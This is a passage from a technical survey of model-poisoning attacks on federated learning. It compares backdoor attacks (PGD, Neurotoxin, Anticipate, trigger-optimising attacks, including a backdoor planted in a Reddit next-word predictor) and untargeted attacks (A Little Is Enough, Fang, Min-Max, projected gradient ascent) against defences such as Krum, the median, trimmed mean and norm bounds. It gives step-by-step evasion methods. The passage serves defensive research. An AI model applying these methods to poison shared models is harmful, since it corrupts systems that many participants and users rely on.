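The server defended itself with clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median or small added noise. The attacker had one client in every tenth round, and Wang and colleagues ran these tests on the plane, digit and tweet tasks. Both PGD versions got past all five defences once they had tuned the distance limit. (They did not run the boosted version against Krum, which makes boosting unnecessary.)

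An attacker who changed only the data could still plant the backdoor against clipping and the geometric median, though both defences slowed the attack. On the plane task, the attack failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on mislabelled planes moved the malicious model too far from the others. On the tweet task, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

In these experiments, PGD was most useful for keeping the attacker inconspicuous. On the plane task, the attacker could move up to 2 units from the global model when the server clipped updates to a norm of 2, but this was too far for Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Against those defences, the attack worked with limits that began at 0.5 or 1.5 and halved about every 350 rounds. An attacker in a real system would have to find such values without being able to rerun the training.

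The evidence on noise as a defence is less clear. Adding enough noise suppressed the backdoor but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues was surprised that the noise defence had failed and suspected that they had not calibrated it well, since accuracy on the main task had barely changed.

Another reviewer asked why they had not tested the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later ran edge-case attacks against both in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. A tenth of the clients were malicious and trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. On handwritten characters, the backdoor worked 92% of the time under plain averaging, 89% under the median and 93% under the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, it worked 47% of the time under averaging,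 51% under the median and 57% under the trimmed mean.

### Why Krum can help the attacker

A malicious update that Krum selects reaches the global model undiluted, so Krum can give an attacker more influence than averaging does. Suppose ten clients take part in a round and one sends an unboosted malicious update Δ. Averaging adds Δ/10 to the global model. If Krum selects the malicious update with probability q, it adds qΔ on average. Krum therefore gives the attacker more influence when q is above 1/10, the probability of picking that client at random. An attacker can raise q above 1/10 by keeping its update short and close to the others, particularly when honest clients have heterogeneous data and their own updates are far apart.

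In tests by Dao and colleagues, Krum raised the success of the edge-case backdoor from 92% to 97% on handwritten characters but lowered it from 47% to 33% on CIFAR-10. In another of their tests, the backdoor used a fixed pixel pattern, and all malicious clients attacked together in a single round with boosted updates. Under Krum, this backdoor still worked on 76% of CIFAR-10 images, because the boosted updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

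### Honest clients with unusual data

Krum and Multi-Krum compare updates by distance, so they can also reject honest clients whose unusual data produces unusual updates. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients and counted how often each defence accepted their updates. Krum never selected any of them. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only in rounds where several of these clients took part and their updates were close to each other.

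In a second experiment they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum rejected the attacker and kept the backdoor out. It also rejected the client with the WOW planes, and the global model was poor at recognising them. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

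Adding more noise also reduced the model's accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes faster than its accuracy on CIFAR-10's ordinary planes. A model learns rare inputs from few examples, so there is less training to repair the damage. This is a serious problem for federated learning, which is meant to learn from many different people, because the defence removes the contributions of those whose data differ most from the majority's.

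### Common and rare targets

Lycklama and colleagues tried to explain why one group had found norm bounds effective and the other had not. They tested both kinds of backdoor in the same two systems, one classifying handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients in each round, and the other classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40 of 100. For the common targets, the attacker wanted 7s from the dataset's own writers classified as 1s and green cars classified as birds. The rare targets were the Swedish 7s and the Southwest planes.

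The experiments also varied how often the attacker took part. A one-round attacker controls one client in a single round. A continuous attacker controls a client in every round, or 3.3% of each round's clients for the digits and 2.5% for the photographs. The table shows the attacks' results without a bound and with a bound of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates.

| Attacker | Common targets | Rare targets |
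|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Succeeds, but honest training removes the backdoor within a few rounds | Succeeds, and lasts at least 200 rounds on the digits |
| One round, with the bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with the bound | Stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after about 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs |

The two earlier results fit into this table. Sun and colleagues attacked common 7s, and Wang and colleagues attacked rare ones. A looser bound is unlikely to explain the second group's success, since they clipped digit updates to a length of 2, below the 3 that had stopped the earlier attack. (The comparison is rough, because the networks differed.)

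When the target is common, honest clients have many correctly labelled examples of it and undo the attacker's change in each round. A norm bound makes the attacker's updates too small to outweigh these corrections. When the target is rare, hardly any clients undo the change, so small contributions accumulate. Lycklama and colleagues tested this explanation with images of random noise, which no honest client would have. Even under the bound, the continuous attacker got the digit model to memorise the attacker's labels for these images almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

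In another test, they added a small pattern of pixels to each image of a common target. This made the inputs rare, and the attack began to work under the same bound. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on the photographs. An attacker who can add such a pattern to the input therefore does not need to find naturally rare images.

Using rare inputs does not always make a backdoor last, though. When Dao and colleagues tested backdoors under plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor on handwritten characters lasted 198 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 48 for a fixed pixel pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pixel pattern lasted 263 rounds, while the edge-case backdoor was already below their 50% threshold when the attack stopped.

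With enough malicious clients, an attacker can overcome the bound even for common targets. On the digits, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in a round, and above 50% when it controlled 26.7%. On the photographs, the success rate was low when up to 5% of the clients were malicious and passed 50% when half were.

### Choosing the bound

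These results depend on choosing a norm bound that suits the system. Lycklama and colleagues tested fixed bounds against a continuous attacker using the common targets, and found that a bound of 1 worked for the digits and 5 for the photographs. Looser bounds, 10 for the digits and 30 for the photographs, let the backdoor in. Tighter bounds, 0.1 for the digits and 1 for the photographs, slowed honest training because clients had to shorten their updates too much.

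A fixed bound also becomes looser over time, because honest updates shrink as the model improves. A limit that suits the first rounds therefore gives a malicious client more and more relative influence later. Lycklama and colleagues instead based the bound on the median length of the updates in the current round, because a few extremely long updates affect the median much less than the mean. They multiplied the median by 1.5, since a bound at the median itself would shorten half of all updates. The resulting limits ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs, and the model learned the main task as fast as before.

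### Neurotoxin

Backdoors fade because honest clients keep changing the weights that hold them. In any round, a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change that honest clients make, and *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) avoids those weights. The attacker finds the few percent of weights that changed most in the global model during the previous round, and sets its own gradient to zero there at every training step. This is still projected gradient descent, but the allowed set is smaller because the update must both stay within the norm bound and leave those weights unchanged.

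A smaller set can't contain a better update for the current round, so the attacker gives up some immediate success in the hope that the backdoor lasts. Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the last attack in which it still works more than half the time. They trained a next-word predictor on Reddit comments with 8,000 devices, ten per round, and clipped updates as tightly as they could without slowing training. After 40 malicious rounds, a backdoor that made the model add an insult after a phrase about people lasted 17 rounds with the ordinary attack and 70 with Neurotoxin. When they shortened the trigger to a single common word and attacked in 80 rounds, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds with the ordinary attack and 122 with Neurotoxin.

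Adding a small amount of noise shortened the backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 with Neurotoxin, and from 17 to 13 without it. The proportional drop was larger with Neurotoxin because noise changes every weight, including those that honest clients leave alone, which Neurotoxin targets.

Dao and colleagues later found that the advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share one dataset. If each trains on its own data, they avoid different weights, and their combined changes overlap more with those of honest clients. Dao and colleagues also point out that the original experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same poisoned data.

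### Anticipate

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) introduces Anticipate, an attack that takes the honest clients into account more directly by simulating what will happen after the attacker sends its update. The attacker uses its own data to imitate a few honest clients, averages their updates with the malicious one, and simulates several further rounds in which it does not take part. It adds up its loss over all the simulated models and computes how changing the malicious update would affect that total. Then it adjusts the update, draws new data for the imitated clients and repeats the simulation.

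An attack that looks further ahead than the next average is not strictly first-order, because it uses second derivatives of the loss, which PGD does not. One honest training step turns the weights w into w − α∇L(w), where α is the step size and L the honest loss. To find out how a change in w affects the result, the attacker has to differentiate this step, which gives I − α∇²L(w), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L(w) is the matrix of second derivatives. This takes longer to compute than PGD, but Wen and colleagues expect the delay to go unnoticed among slow phones and connections.

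In the main test of Anticipate, on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, the attacker took part in 100 random rounds out of the first 500 and supplied 100 of the 20,000 updates in training. From the last attack onwards, Anticipate's backdoor worked 74% of the time on average, compared with 48% for an ordinary attack. On Reddit the figures were 31% and 11%, and on tweets 30% and 27%. Anticipate also did better overall than Neurotoxin, which made the backdoor last longer but was slow to plant it.

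The ordinary attack in these tests trained without a limit and then scaled its update to the bound, so the figures don't measure how much Anticipate gains over PGD. Wen and colleagues concluded that a norm bound alone is not a sufficient defence. Their result differs from that in *RoFL*, where Anticipate failed on common targets, because they made the inputs rare by putting a pixel pattern on the photographs and rare names in the tweets. They also report that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median mitigate the attack, which they had designed only for norm bounds.

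### Where PGD ranks

A revised version of *RoFL* compares all three attacks on common targets. Under a well-chosen bound, their backdoor accuracy differed by less than ten percent, but this is weak evidence that they are equally strong, because all three failed and had little room to differ. The comparison is more informative when the attacker has more clients per round and the attacks succeed. Lycklama and colleagues found that the three still performed similarly in that setting, with Anticipate gaining the most over plain data poisoning.

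Under a loose bound of 15 times the median, the attacks succeeded and their results diverged. PGD did best on the digits and Neurotoxin did best on the photographs, so a ranking from one dataset would have been wrong for the other.

Data poisoning came fairly close to all of the model poisoning attacks. It reached at least 60% of their backdoor accuracy on common targets and at least half on rare targets, and it did about as well as they did on the random-noise images. A tight norm bound removes most of the advantage an attacker gains from writing its own update, so how well it optimises that update matters less. The choice of target made a much larger difference. Under the same bound, backdoor accuracy never exceeded 10% for one target but eventually passed 50% for another.

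PGD is therefore a reasonable way to test a norm bound, but these experiments do not support calling it the strongest attack. Its standard form also optimises only one round ahead, which is a disadvantage if the attacker wants the backdoor to last.

The comparison in *RoFL* does not show that Neurotoxin is the stronger attack under a tight norm bound, although newer work often treats it as stronger. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes Neurotoxin as stealthier and more resilient than attacks that change all the weights.

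### Attacks that optimise the trigger

Backdoor papers now rarely compare their attacks directly with PGD on the update. *DOPA* (2025), for example, proposes a single-client attack and tests it against 13 aggregation rules, but its baselines are Neurotoxin, which it labels an early-stage attack, and A3FL, which it treats as the state of the art. A3FL is one of a newer group of attacks that optimise the trigger, the mark on the input that activates the backdoor.

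Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six earlier attacks with their own, EDBA, in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. They used CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, made a quarter of the clients malicious and clipped updates to a length of 3. Clipping cut Neurotoxin's success rate from 95% to 10% and that of a boosted attack from 100% to 10%. Three attacks that optimise the trigger, A3FL, IBA and EDBA, all stayed above 99%. Chameleon kept a 95% success rate without an optimised trigger, by changing how the model represents the poisoned images.

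Dao and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in their benchmark, which used fewer malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate of a boosted one-round attack from 99% to 0%. When attackers took part over many rounds, clipping reduced A3FL's success rate only from 97% to 90% and left IBA's at 100%. Dao and colleagues had first corrected an error in A3FL's published code that allowed pixel values no real image can have. The correction made the attack noticeably weaker.

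These attacks apply gradient search to the model's inputs, the use for which PGD became well known. The attacker follows the gradient to find a pattern that pushes the current global model towards the wrong answer, then trains the model to respond to it more strongly. Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. No limit on updates can prevent that part of the attack, because the trigger exploits a weakness left by honest training.

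## Lowering accuracy: from fixed directions to projected gradient ascent

An untargeted attacker's main difficulty is getting a harmful update past the server's aggregation rule, since it has no trigger to optimise or backdoor to hide. Early attacks moved updates in a fixed direction derived from honest ones. Projected gradient ascent (PGA), the untargeted counterpart of PGD, instead finds the direction from the gradient of the loss.

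### A direction and a length

Suppose that m of the n clients in a round are malicious and all send the same update Δ′. Let R be the server's aggregation rule and Δ̄ the average of the honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

maximise over Δ′: ‖ Δ̄ − R(Δ′, …, Δ′, Δₘ₊₁, …, Δₙ) ‖.

The attacker wants the aggregate that includes the malicious updates to be as far as possible from the plain average of the benign updates. Sending identical copies of one malicious update helps against rules such as Krum, because each copy has the others as close neighbours.

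Solving this directly is hard. The update has one number per weight, and most robust rules have no useful gradient to follow. The usual way round this is to search along a single line,

Δ′ = Δ̄ + γ · u,

where u is a direction fixed in advance and the scale γ controls how far the attacker goes. That splits the problem into two choices, a direction and a length. Under plain averaging neither takes much thought, since a large enough γ ruins the model in almost any direction. A norm bound fixes the length and leaves only the direction. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean limit both, in ways that depend on the honest updates.

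### A shift of a few standard deviations

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* sets each weight j of the malicious update to

Δ′ⱼ = μⱼ + z · σⱼ,

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that weight across the honest updates. The attacker estimates both from its own clients and does not need to know the server's rule. The direction has nothing to do with the loss. It moves every weight upwards, whether or not that harms the model. *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defence, writes the same attack with a minus sign.

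Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the malicious value is likely to be the median. With 50 clients, a majority is 26, so an attacker with 12 malicious clients needs 14 honest clients whose values lie further out than its own. The formula sets z so that 14/50, or 28%, of a normal distribution lies beyond it. Then Φ(z) = 36/50 = 0.72, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so z ≈ 0.58.

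That is slightly too high, because only the 38 honest clients can lie beyond the malicious value, and 28% of 38 is between 10 and 11, fewer than the 14 needed. Using 14/38 instead gives z ≈ 0.34.

Baruch and colleagues used much larger shifts in their own experiments. They calculated z = 1.75 for 24 malicious clients out of 50, reduced it to 1.5 to allow for estimation errors, and used that value on MNIST with 12 malicious clients out of 51. Only two or three of the 39 honest clients would lie further out than that. On CIFAR-10 they used z = 1. *FedSECA* also reports that the formula was ineffective when the clients were a few large organisations, and sets z slightly above 1 by trial. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how strong the attack can be, and a defence that passes a test with z = 0.58 may have faced a weak version.

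Krum is vulnerable because a malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, even when every one of its weights is shifted from the mean. Let S be the sum of the variances σⱼ² over all weights, and let z be the size of the shift in standard deviations. If honest updates vary independently around the mean, the squared distance between two of them is about 2S. The squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)S, which is smaller whenever z is below 1. When the malicious clients send identical copies, this limit rises to about 1.36 with 12 malicious clients out of 51. In the MNIST test, Krum chose the malicious update even at z = 1.5, so real updates allowed a larger shift than this simple model does.

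On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious, Krum lost 66% of the accuracy the model reached without an attack. Bulyan lost 52% and the trimmed mean 45%. Plain averaging lost only 28% because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, for example, 24% of clients shifting by 1.5 standard deviations move the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum still lost 33% when only 5% of clients were malicious.

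The attack depends on disagreement among honest clients, which Baruch and colleagues describe in the conference version of their paper as high variance between clients' gradients. Their results on two tasks fit this. When every client shifted its weights by one standard deviation and the server used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop to CIFAR-10 being harder, which makes clients disagree more about which way to move.

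### Pushing against training

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, chose a direction that opposes what the honest clients are doing. For each weight j, let sⱼ be 1 if the weight would rise this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. Their attacker maximises

Σⱼ sⱼ · (wⱼ − w′ⱼ),

where w is the next global model without the attack and w′ is the model with it. Unlike plain distance, this sum counts a change only if it goes against the direction of training. They also tried plain distance. Both goals worked well against Krum, but the directed one did much better against the median and the trimmed mean.

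Against Krum, the malicious update is −λs, so every weight moves by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The attacker calculates an upper limit on λ from the distances between honest models, then halves λ from there until Krum picks the malicious update. The remaining malicious clients send updates very close to that one, which makes Krum more likely to pick it. Because the search stops at the first success, it can end with little more than half the largest λ that Krum would have accepted.

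The Fang attack fails in the earlier example of ten clients and one weight. The honest updates there average 1.0, and Krum accepts a malicious value only between 0.9 and 1.1. The attack would send a negative value, which Krum would reject however small it was. The attack works only when honest updates are widely spread compared with their average.

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest ones, on the side that opposes training. If a weight would otherwise rise, all malicious clients send values below the lowest honest one. Fang and colleagues state that no other choice does better by their measure. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own clients and sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

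Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on moderately heterogeneous data. The table gives the error rates of neural networks in per cent. Each cell lists the rate without an attack, then with an attacker who sees only its own clients, then with one who sees all clients.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 11 → 75 / 77 | 6 → 14 / 23 | 6 → 28 / 32 |
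| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 16 → 90 / 91 | 10 → 26 / 28 | 9 → 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST, tissue images | 29 → 73 / 81 | 17 → 69 / 69 | 17 → 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer records | 3 → 17 / 17 | 2 → 14 / 15 | 3 → 17 / 18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. Random noise and label flipping from the same 20 clients each left Krum's error unchanged on Fashion-MNIST and lowered it by one percentage point on MNIST. Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker less than one might expect, except against the trimmed mean on MNIST. The attacker needs to know the aggregation rule or guess one. Fang and colleagues found that attacks designed for a guessed rule sometimes worked against the real one.

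### Searching for the largest scale that passes

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) kept a fixed direction u but searched more carefully for the scale γ. The attacker sends Δ̄ + γu and tries a large γ first, then lowers γ if the update fails to meet the attacker's condition and raises it if the update succeeds. The step halves each time, so the search closes in on the largest γ that works instead of stopping at the first success.

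The condition depends on the aggregation rule. For Krum, the server must select a malicious update. For Multi-Krum, it must include all the malicious updates in its average, which also excludes as many honest ones as possible. Every update has some effect on the median and the trimmed mean, so for these rules the attacker looks for the γ that moves the aggregate furthest from the average of the honest updates.

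They tried three directions:

- the reversed honest average, −Δ̄ / ‖Δ̄‖
- the negative standard deviations, −σ
- the negative signs of the honest average, −sign(Δ̄), which is the direction Fang and colleagues used

None of these directions was best everywhere. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, using the standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the signs and 14.2 for the reversed average. On the Purchase data, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, the reversed average was the most effective against every rule. Against Krum on MNIST, the reversed average even raised accuracy by 4.7 points, whereas the signs lowered it by 24.1.

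To choose a direction before attacking a system of 100 clients with 20 malicious ones, an attacker can simulate a smaller system with 20 honest and 4 malicious clients and try each direction there. The direction that worked best in the simulation also worked best in the full system.

For an attacker who does not know the rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace the rule with a general test of whether an update looks ordinary. Min-Max takes the largest γ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

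maxᵢ ‖Δ′ − Δᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖.

Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances instead:

Σᵢ ‖Δ′ − Δᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖².

Min-Sum is usually stricter than Min-Max, so its updates stay closer to the honest ones. That helps against Krum and Bulyan, which readily discard distant updates. Min-Max does better against rules that average many updates, where a few larger deviations can do more harm.

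### What the search gained

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made 20% of the clients malicious in most of their tests. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy when the attacker could not see the honest updates. The attacker knows the server's rule in the Fang and tailored attacks, but not in the other three. The CIFAR-10 results are for the AlexNet network. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits grouped by writer, and is the only one of the three datasets with heterogeneous data.

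| Data and rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | Tailored | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| Purchase, Krum | 62.1 | 4.4 | 60.8 | −17.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
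| Purchase, Multi-Krum | 91.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 1.7 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 92.0 | 1.6 | 22.2 | 1.9 | 26.8 | 14.6 |
| Purchase, median | 87.4 | −1.0 | 14.1 | −1.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 69.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 10.2 | 79.5 | 61.4 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 86.7 | 7.9 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST, median | 77.1 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 16.6 |

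The tailored attack beat the Fang attack in every row. More surprisingly, attacks designed without knowledge of the aggregation rule sometimes beat the one tailored to it. Against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 79.5 points and the tailored attack by 57.1. The tailored attack requires Multi-Krum to select every malicious update, which limits the damage each can do. Multi-Krum selects fewer of Min-Max's updates, but each does more damage.

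Krum on FEMNIST resisted all of the attacks when the attacker could not see the honest updates. The tailored attack lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points in that case, and by 30.0 points when the attacker could see them. Krum selects a single update, so the attacker has to position its malicious update precisely, and it cannot do that using only its own clients' data when data differ across clients.

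The negative numbers mean that the attack improved the model. On Purchase, *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy by 17.7 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small changes acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another likely reason is that the malicious update is close to the average of many clients' updates, while Krum would otherwise have used just one client's update.

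The older attacks still lowered accuracy more in some settings. Against Bulyan on MNIST, when the attacker could see the honest updates, *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the tailored attack and 8.2 for Min-Sum. *A Little Is Enough* also slightly outperformed Min-Max and Min-Sum against Krum on CIFAR-10 when the server drew only 10 of 50 clients per round.

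### How much of the gain is real

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr summarise their results as accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times those of the strongest earlier attacks. The upper figure is not very informative, because the ratio becomes huge when the earlier attack barely works. Against the median on Purchase, with honest updates visible to the attacker, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by only 11.0 points, but this was 55 times the 0.2 points lost to the Fang attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the figure of 60 to Krum on Purchase, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, because the older attack that did not know the aggregation rule raised accuracy there.

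The lower end also needs a correction. The paper's introduction says that, against Bulyan on CIFAR-10, the new attacks lower accuracy by 45.6 and 44.5 points without access to honest updates, compared with 11.8 for Fang and 30.0 for *A Little Is Enough*. In the table, however, 45.6 and 44.5 are the results for attackers who can see the honest updates. The results for attackers who cannot are 34.6 and 41.1. With these figures, the tailored attack's improvement over Fang falls from about 4 times to 2.9 times. For the best attack that does not know the rule, the improvement over *A Little Is Enough* falls from 1.5 times to 1.4 times.

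The older attacks may also have been run at less than full strength. On CIFAR-10 the new attacks mostly used the standard deviations as their direction, which makes Min-Max the same as *A Little Is Enough* apart from the sign and the value of z. By the calculation used for Krum above, Min-Max allows a shift of about one standard deviation, or more if some honest updates are unusually far apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set z for the older attack from the number of clients. For 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the published formula gives about 0.47, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used 1 on CIFAR-10. The smaller z probably explains part of the gap between the old and new attacks.

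A similar doubt applies to the Fang attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as starting from the average of the honest updates and subtracting signs, but the original attack starts from the current global model. Fang and colleagues had also tried starting from the honest update that Krum would have selected, which is closer to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's description, and found it less effective.

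The trimmed mean is a useful check on what the better search contributed, because moving malicious values further has no effect once they lie beyond all the honest ones. A larger scale therefore cannot explain why the tailored attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.8 points and the Fang attack by 15.8 when both could see the honest updates. The difference in direction can. The negative standard deviations used by the tailored attack push every weight down in every round, whereas the signs used by the Fang attack change whenever training changes direction, so its later rounds reverse much of the effect of earlier ones, as Xie and colleagues later found. On MNIST, however, the tailored attack also used the signs and still lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, against 1.8 for the Fang attack. Fang and colleagues' argument implies that the two should have been about equal there, so some of the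 difference must come from how the attacks were implemented.

Even with these corrections, the new attacks were clearly stronger in most settings, and some margins were too large for a change of z to explain. Earlier tests had therefore overstated how robust the rules were.

### Projected gradient ascent, step by step

PGA keeps the search over the scale and replaces the fixed direction with one that the attacker computes from the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's rule and the current global model wₜ, and holds only the data of the clients it controls. It proceeds as follows:

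1. Train honestly on that data to get a set of ordinary updates. Compute their average Δ̄ and their average length τ.
2. Start again from wₜ and train on clean data in reverse, so that each step raises the loss: w ← w + α∇L(w), where α is the step size. Call the result w′.
3. Scale the difference to the length of an ordinary update: Δ′ = τ · (w′ − wₜ) / ‖w′ − wₜ‖.
4. For each scale γ from 1 up to a chosen maximum, run the server's rule on copies of γΔ′ together with the ordinary updates, and measure how far the result is from Δ̄.
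5. Send γΔ′ for the γ that gave the largest distance.

(The published pseudocode leaves out the line that stores the largest distance so far, so anyone who copies it exactly will get the wrong scale.)

The loop in step 4 treats the server's rule as a black box, so it needs no gradient through the rule. For Krum and the trimmed mean, that gradient is often zero. To attack a new rule, the attacker only has to replace the function that the loop calls. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version for Multi-Krum, the attacker looks for the largest γ at which the rule selects all the malicious updates, as in the 2021 attack. For the trimmed mean, the attacker runs the loop unchanged.

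The attacker doesn't need the loop against plain averaging or a norm bound. Plain averaging puts no limit on an update's length, so the attacker multiplies its update by a number such as 10²⁰, and a single malicious client can wreck the model in one round. A norm bound limits only the length, to a value the attacker knows, so the attacker scales its update to exactly that length.

Since γ starts at 1, the attacker never sends an update shorter than an average honest one. This does not weaken the attack against a norm bound. Against a rule that compares distances, however, a shorter update might pass where one of average length fails, and PGA as published would not find it.

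### PGA and the PGD backdoor attack

Both attacks train a model towards a harmful goal and limit how far it can move. PGA raises the loss on correctly labelled examples and, unlike the backdoor attack, does not need to preserve accuracy.

The larger difference is that the attack by Sun and colleagues projects repeatedly during training, while PGA trains without limiting the size of the update and rescales it once at the end. PGA is therefore, strictly speaking, gradient ascent followed by scaling.

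That shortcut can fail for a backdoor, because a short step towards a distant model may achieve little. Stopping short matters less for an untargeted attacker, who does not need to reach a particular model. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two versions.

PGA also has no separate boost factor, since the search over γ, or the norm bound itself, sets the final length.

### PGA against the earlier attacks

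Shejwalkar and colleagues compared PGA with *A Little Is Enough*, the Fang attack and the tailored attack from 2021. They used three data sets: FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and Purchase with 5,000. The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round. They measured how far each attack lowered the best accuracy that the global model reached during training. This measure favours the defence, because accuracy lost after the model's peak does not count.

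"Back to the Drawing Board" concludes that PGA outperforms the earlier attacks, but it presents the results for each attack mainly as curves and gives few numbers. How informative the comparison is also depends on the aggregation rule.

Under plain averaging, PGA has no advantage on any of the data sets. All four attacks send enormous updates in a harmful direction, and Shejwalkar and colleagues plot their results as a single line.

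Under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, PGA is similar to the 2021 attack. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) describes the change as tailoring the attack to the data and the global model as well as to the aggregation rule. For the trimmed mean, the two attacks differ in little except the direction, so any gain comes from replacing three fixed directions with gradient ascent. There is reason to expect a gain, because changing the direction alone could more than double the damage in the 2021 results.

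Under a norm bound, the attacks differ only in direction, so PGA should have its clearest advantage. Even then, its effect on CIFAR-10 with 1% of clients malicious was smaller when honest clients had more data. The appendix's explanation, given for the Fang attack and not for PGA, is that more data improves the honest updates without improving the attack.

When 1% or fewer of the clients were malicious, the attacks on robust rules mostly lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so their ranking at that level means little. The losses were larger when 10% were malicious. At that share, the attacks on FEMNIST lowered accuracy more under the trimmed mean than under the norm bound, while on CIFAR-10 the losses were about the same under both rules.

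The paper also ranks the Fang attack above *A Little Is Enough* because the Fang attack adapts to the aggregation rule. The table above supports this ranking only in some cases. On CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* did more damage against three of the four rules, while on Purchase the Fang attack did much more damage against Multi-Krum. Such rankings depend on the data, and there is no reason to think PGA is an exception.

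PGA also requires more knowledge and data than some other attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule cannot run the loop, so Min-Max or Min-Sum is the natural choice. The attacker also needs clean data that resembles the other clients' data. In the CIFAR-10 set-up each client has about 50 images, so an attacker with 1% of the clients has around 500 from which to work out how to damage a model trained on 50,000. The tests covered only four aggregation rules, which did not include Krum, the median or the geometric median.

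### Why direction matters most when the length is capped

Suppose the server clips updates to length τ, no honest update exceeds that, and m of the n clients are malicious. The attack then moves the aggregate away from the honest average by

(m/n) · ‖Δ′ − Δ̄‖.

The distance between Δ′ and Δ̄ is largest when Δ′ has length τ and points exactly opposite to Δ̄, which is the reversed average from 2021. But other directions often do almost as well, because honest updates partly cancel out and leave Δ̄ much shorter than any one of them. If Δ̄ has length τ/10, an update of length τ at right angles to it still achieves 91% of the greatest possible distance. In a model with a million weights, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to Δ̄, so distance hardly distinguishes a harmful direction from a harmless one.

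Updates of the same length can raise the loss by very different amounts. In the linear case worked out earlier, an update of length τ does the most damage if it points along g, the gradient of the ordinary loss. At an angle θ to g, it does cos θ times as much. For a random direction in a model with a million weights, cos θ is typically about 0.001, so a random update of length τ does about a thousandth as much damage as the best one.

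The fixed directions fall in between. Moving every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, gives a cosine of about 0.8 if the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution. If only 1% of the weights have a non-negligible gradient, and those gradients are of equal size, the cosine is 0.1, because most of the update's length comes from weights that do not matter. The standard deviations give the lowest cosine, probably close to zero, because they have the same sign for every weight while the gradient has both signs.

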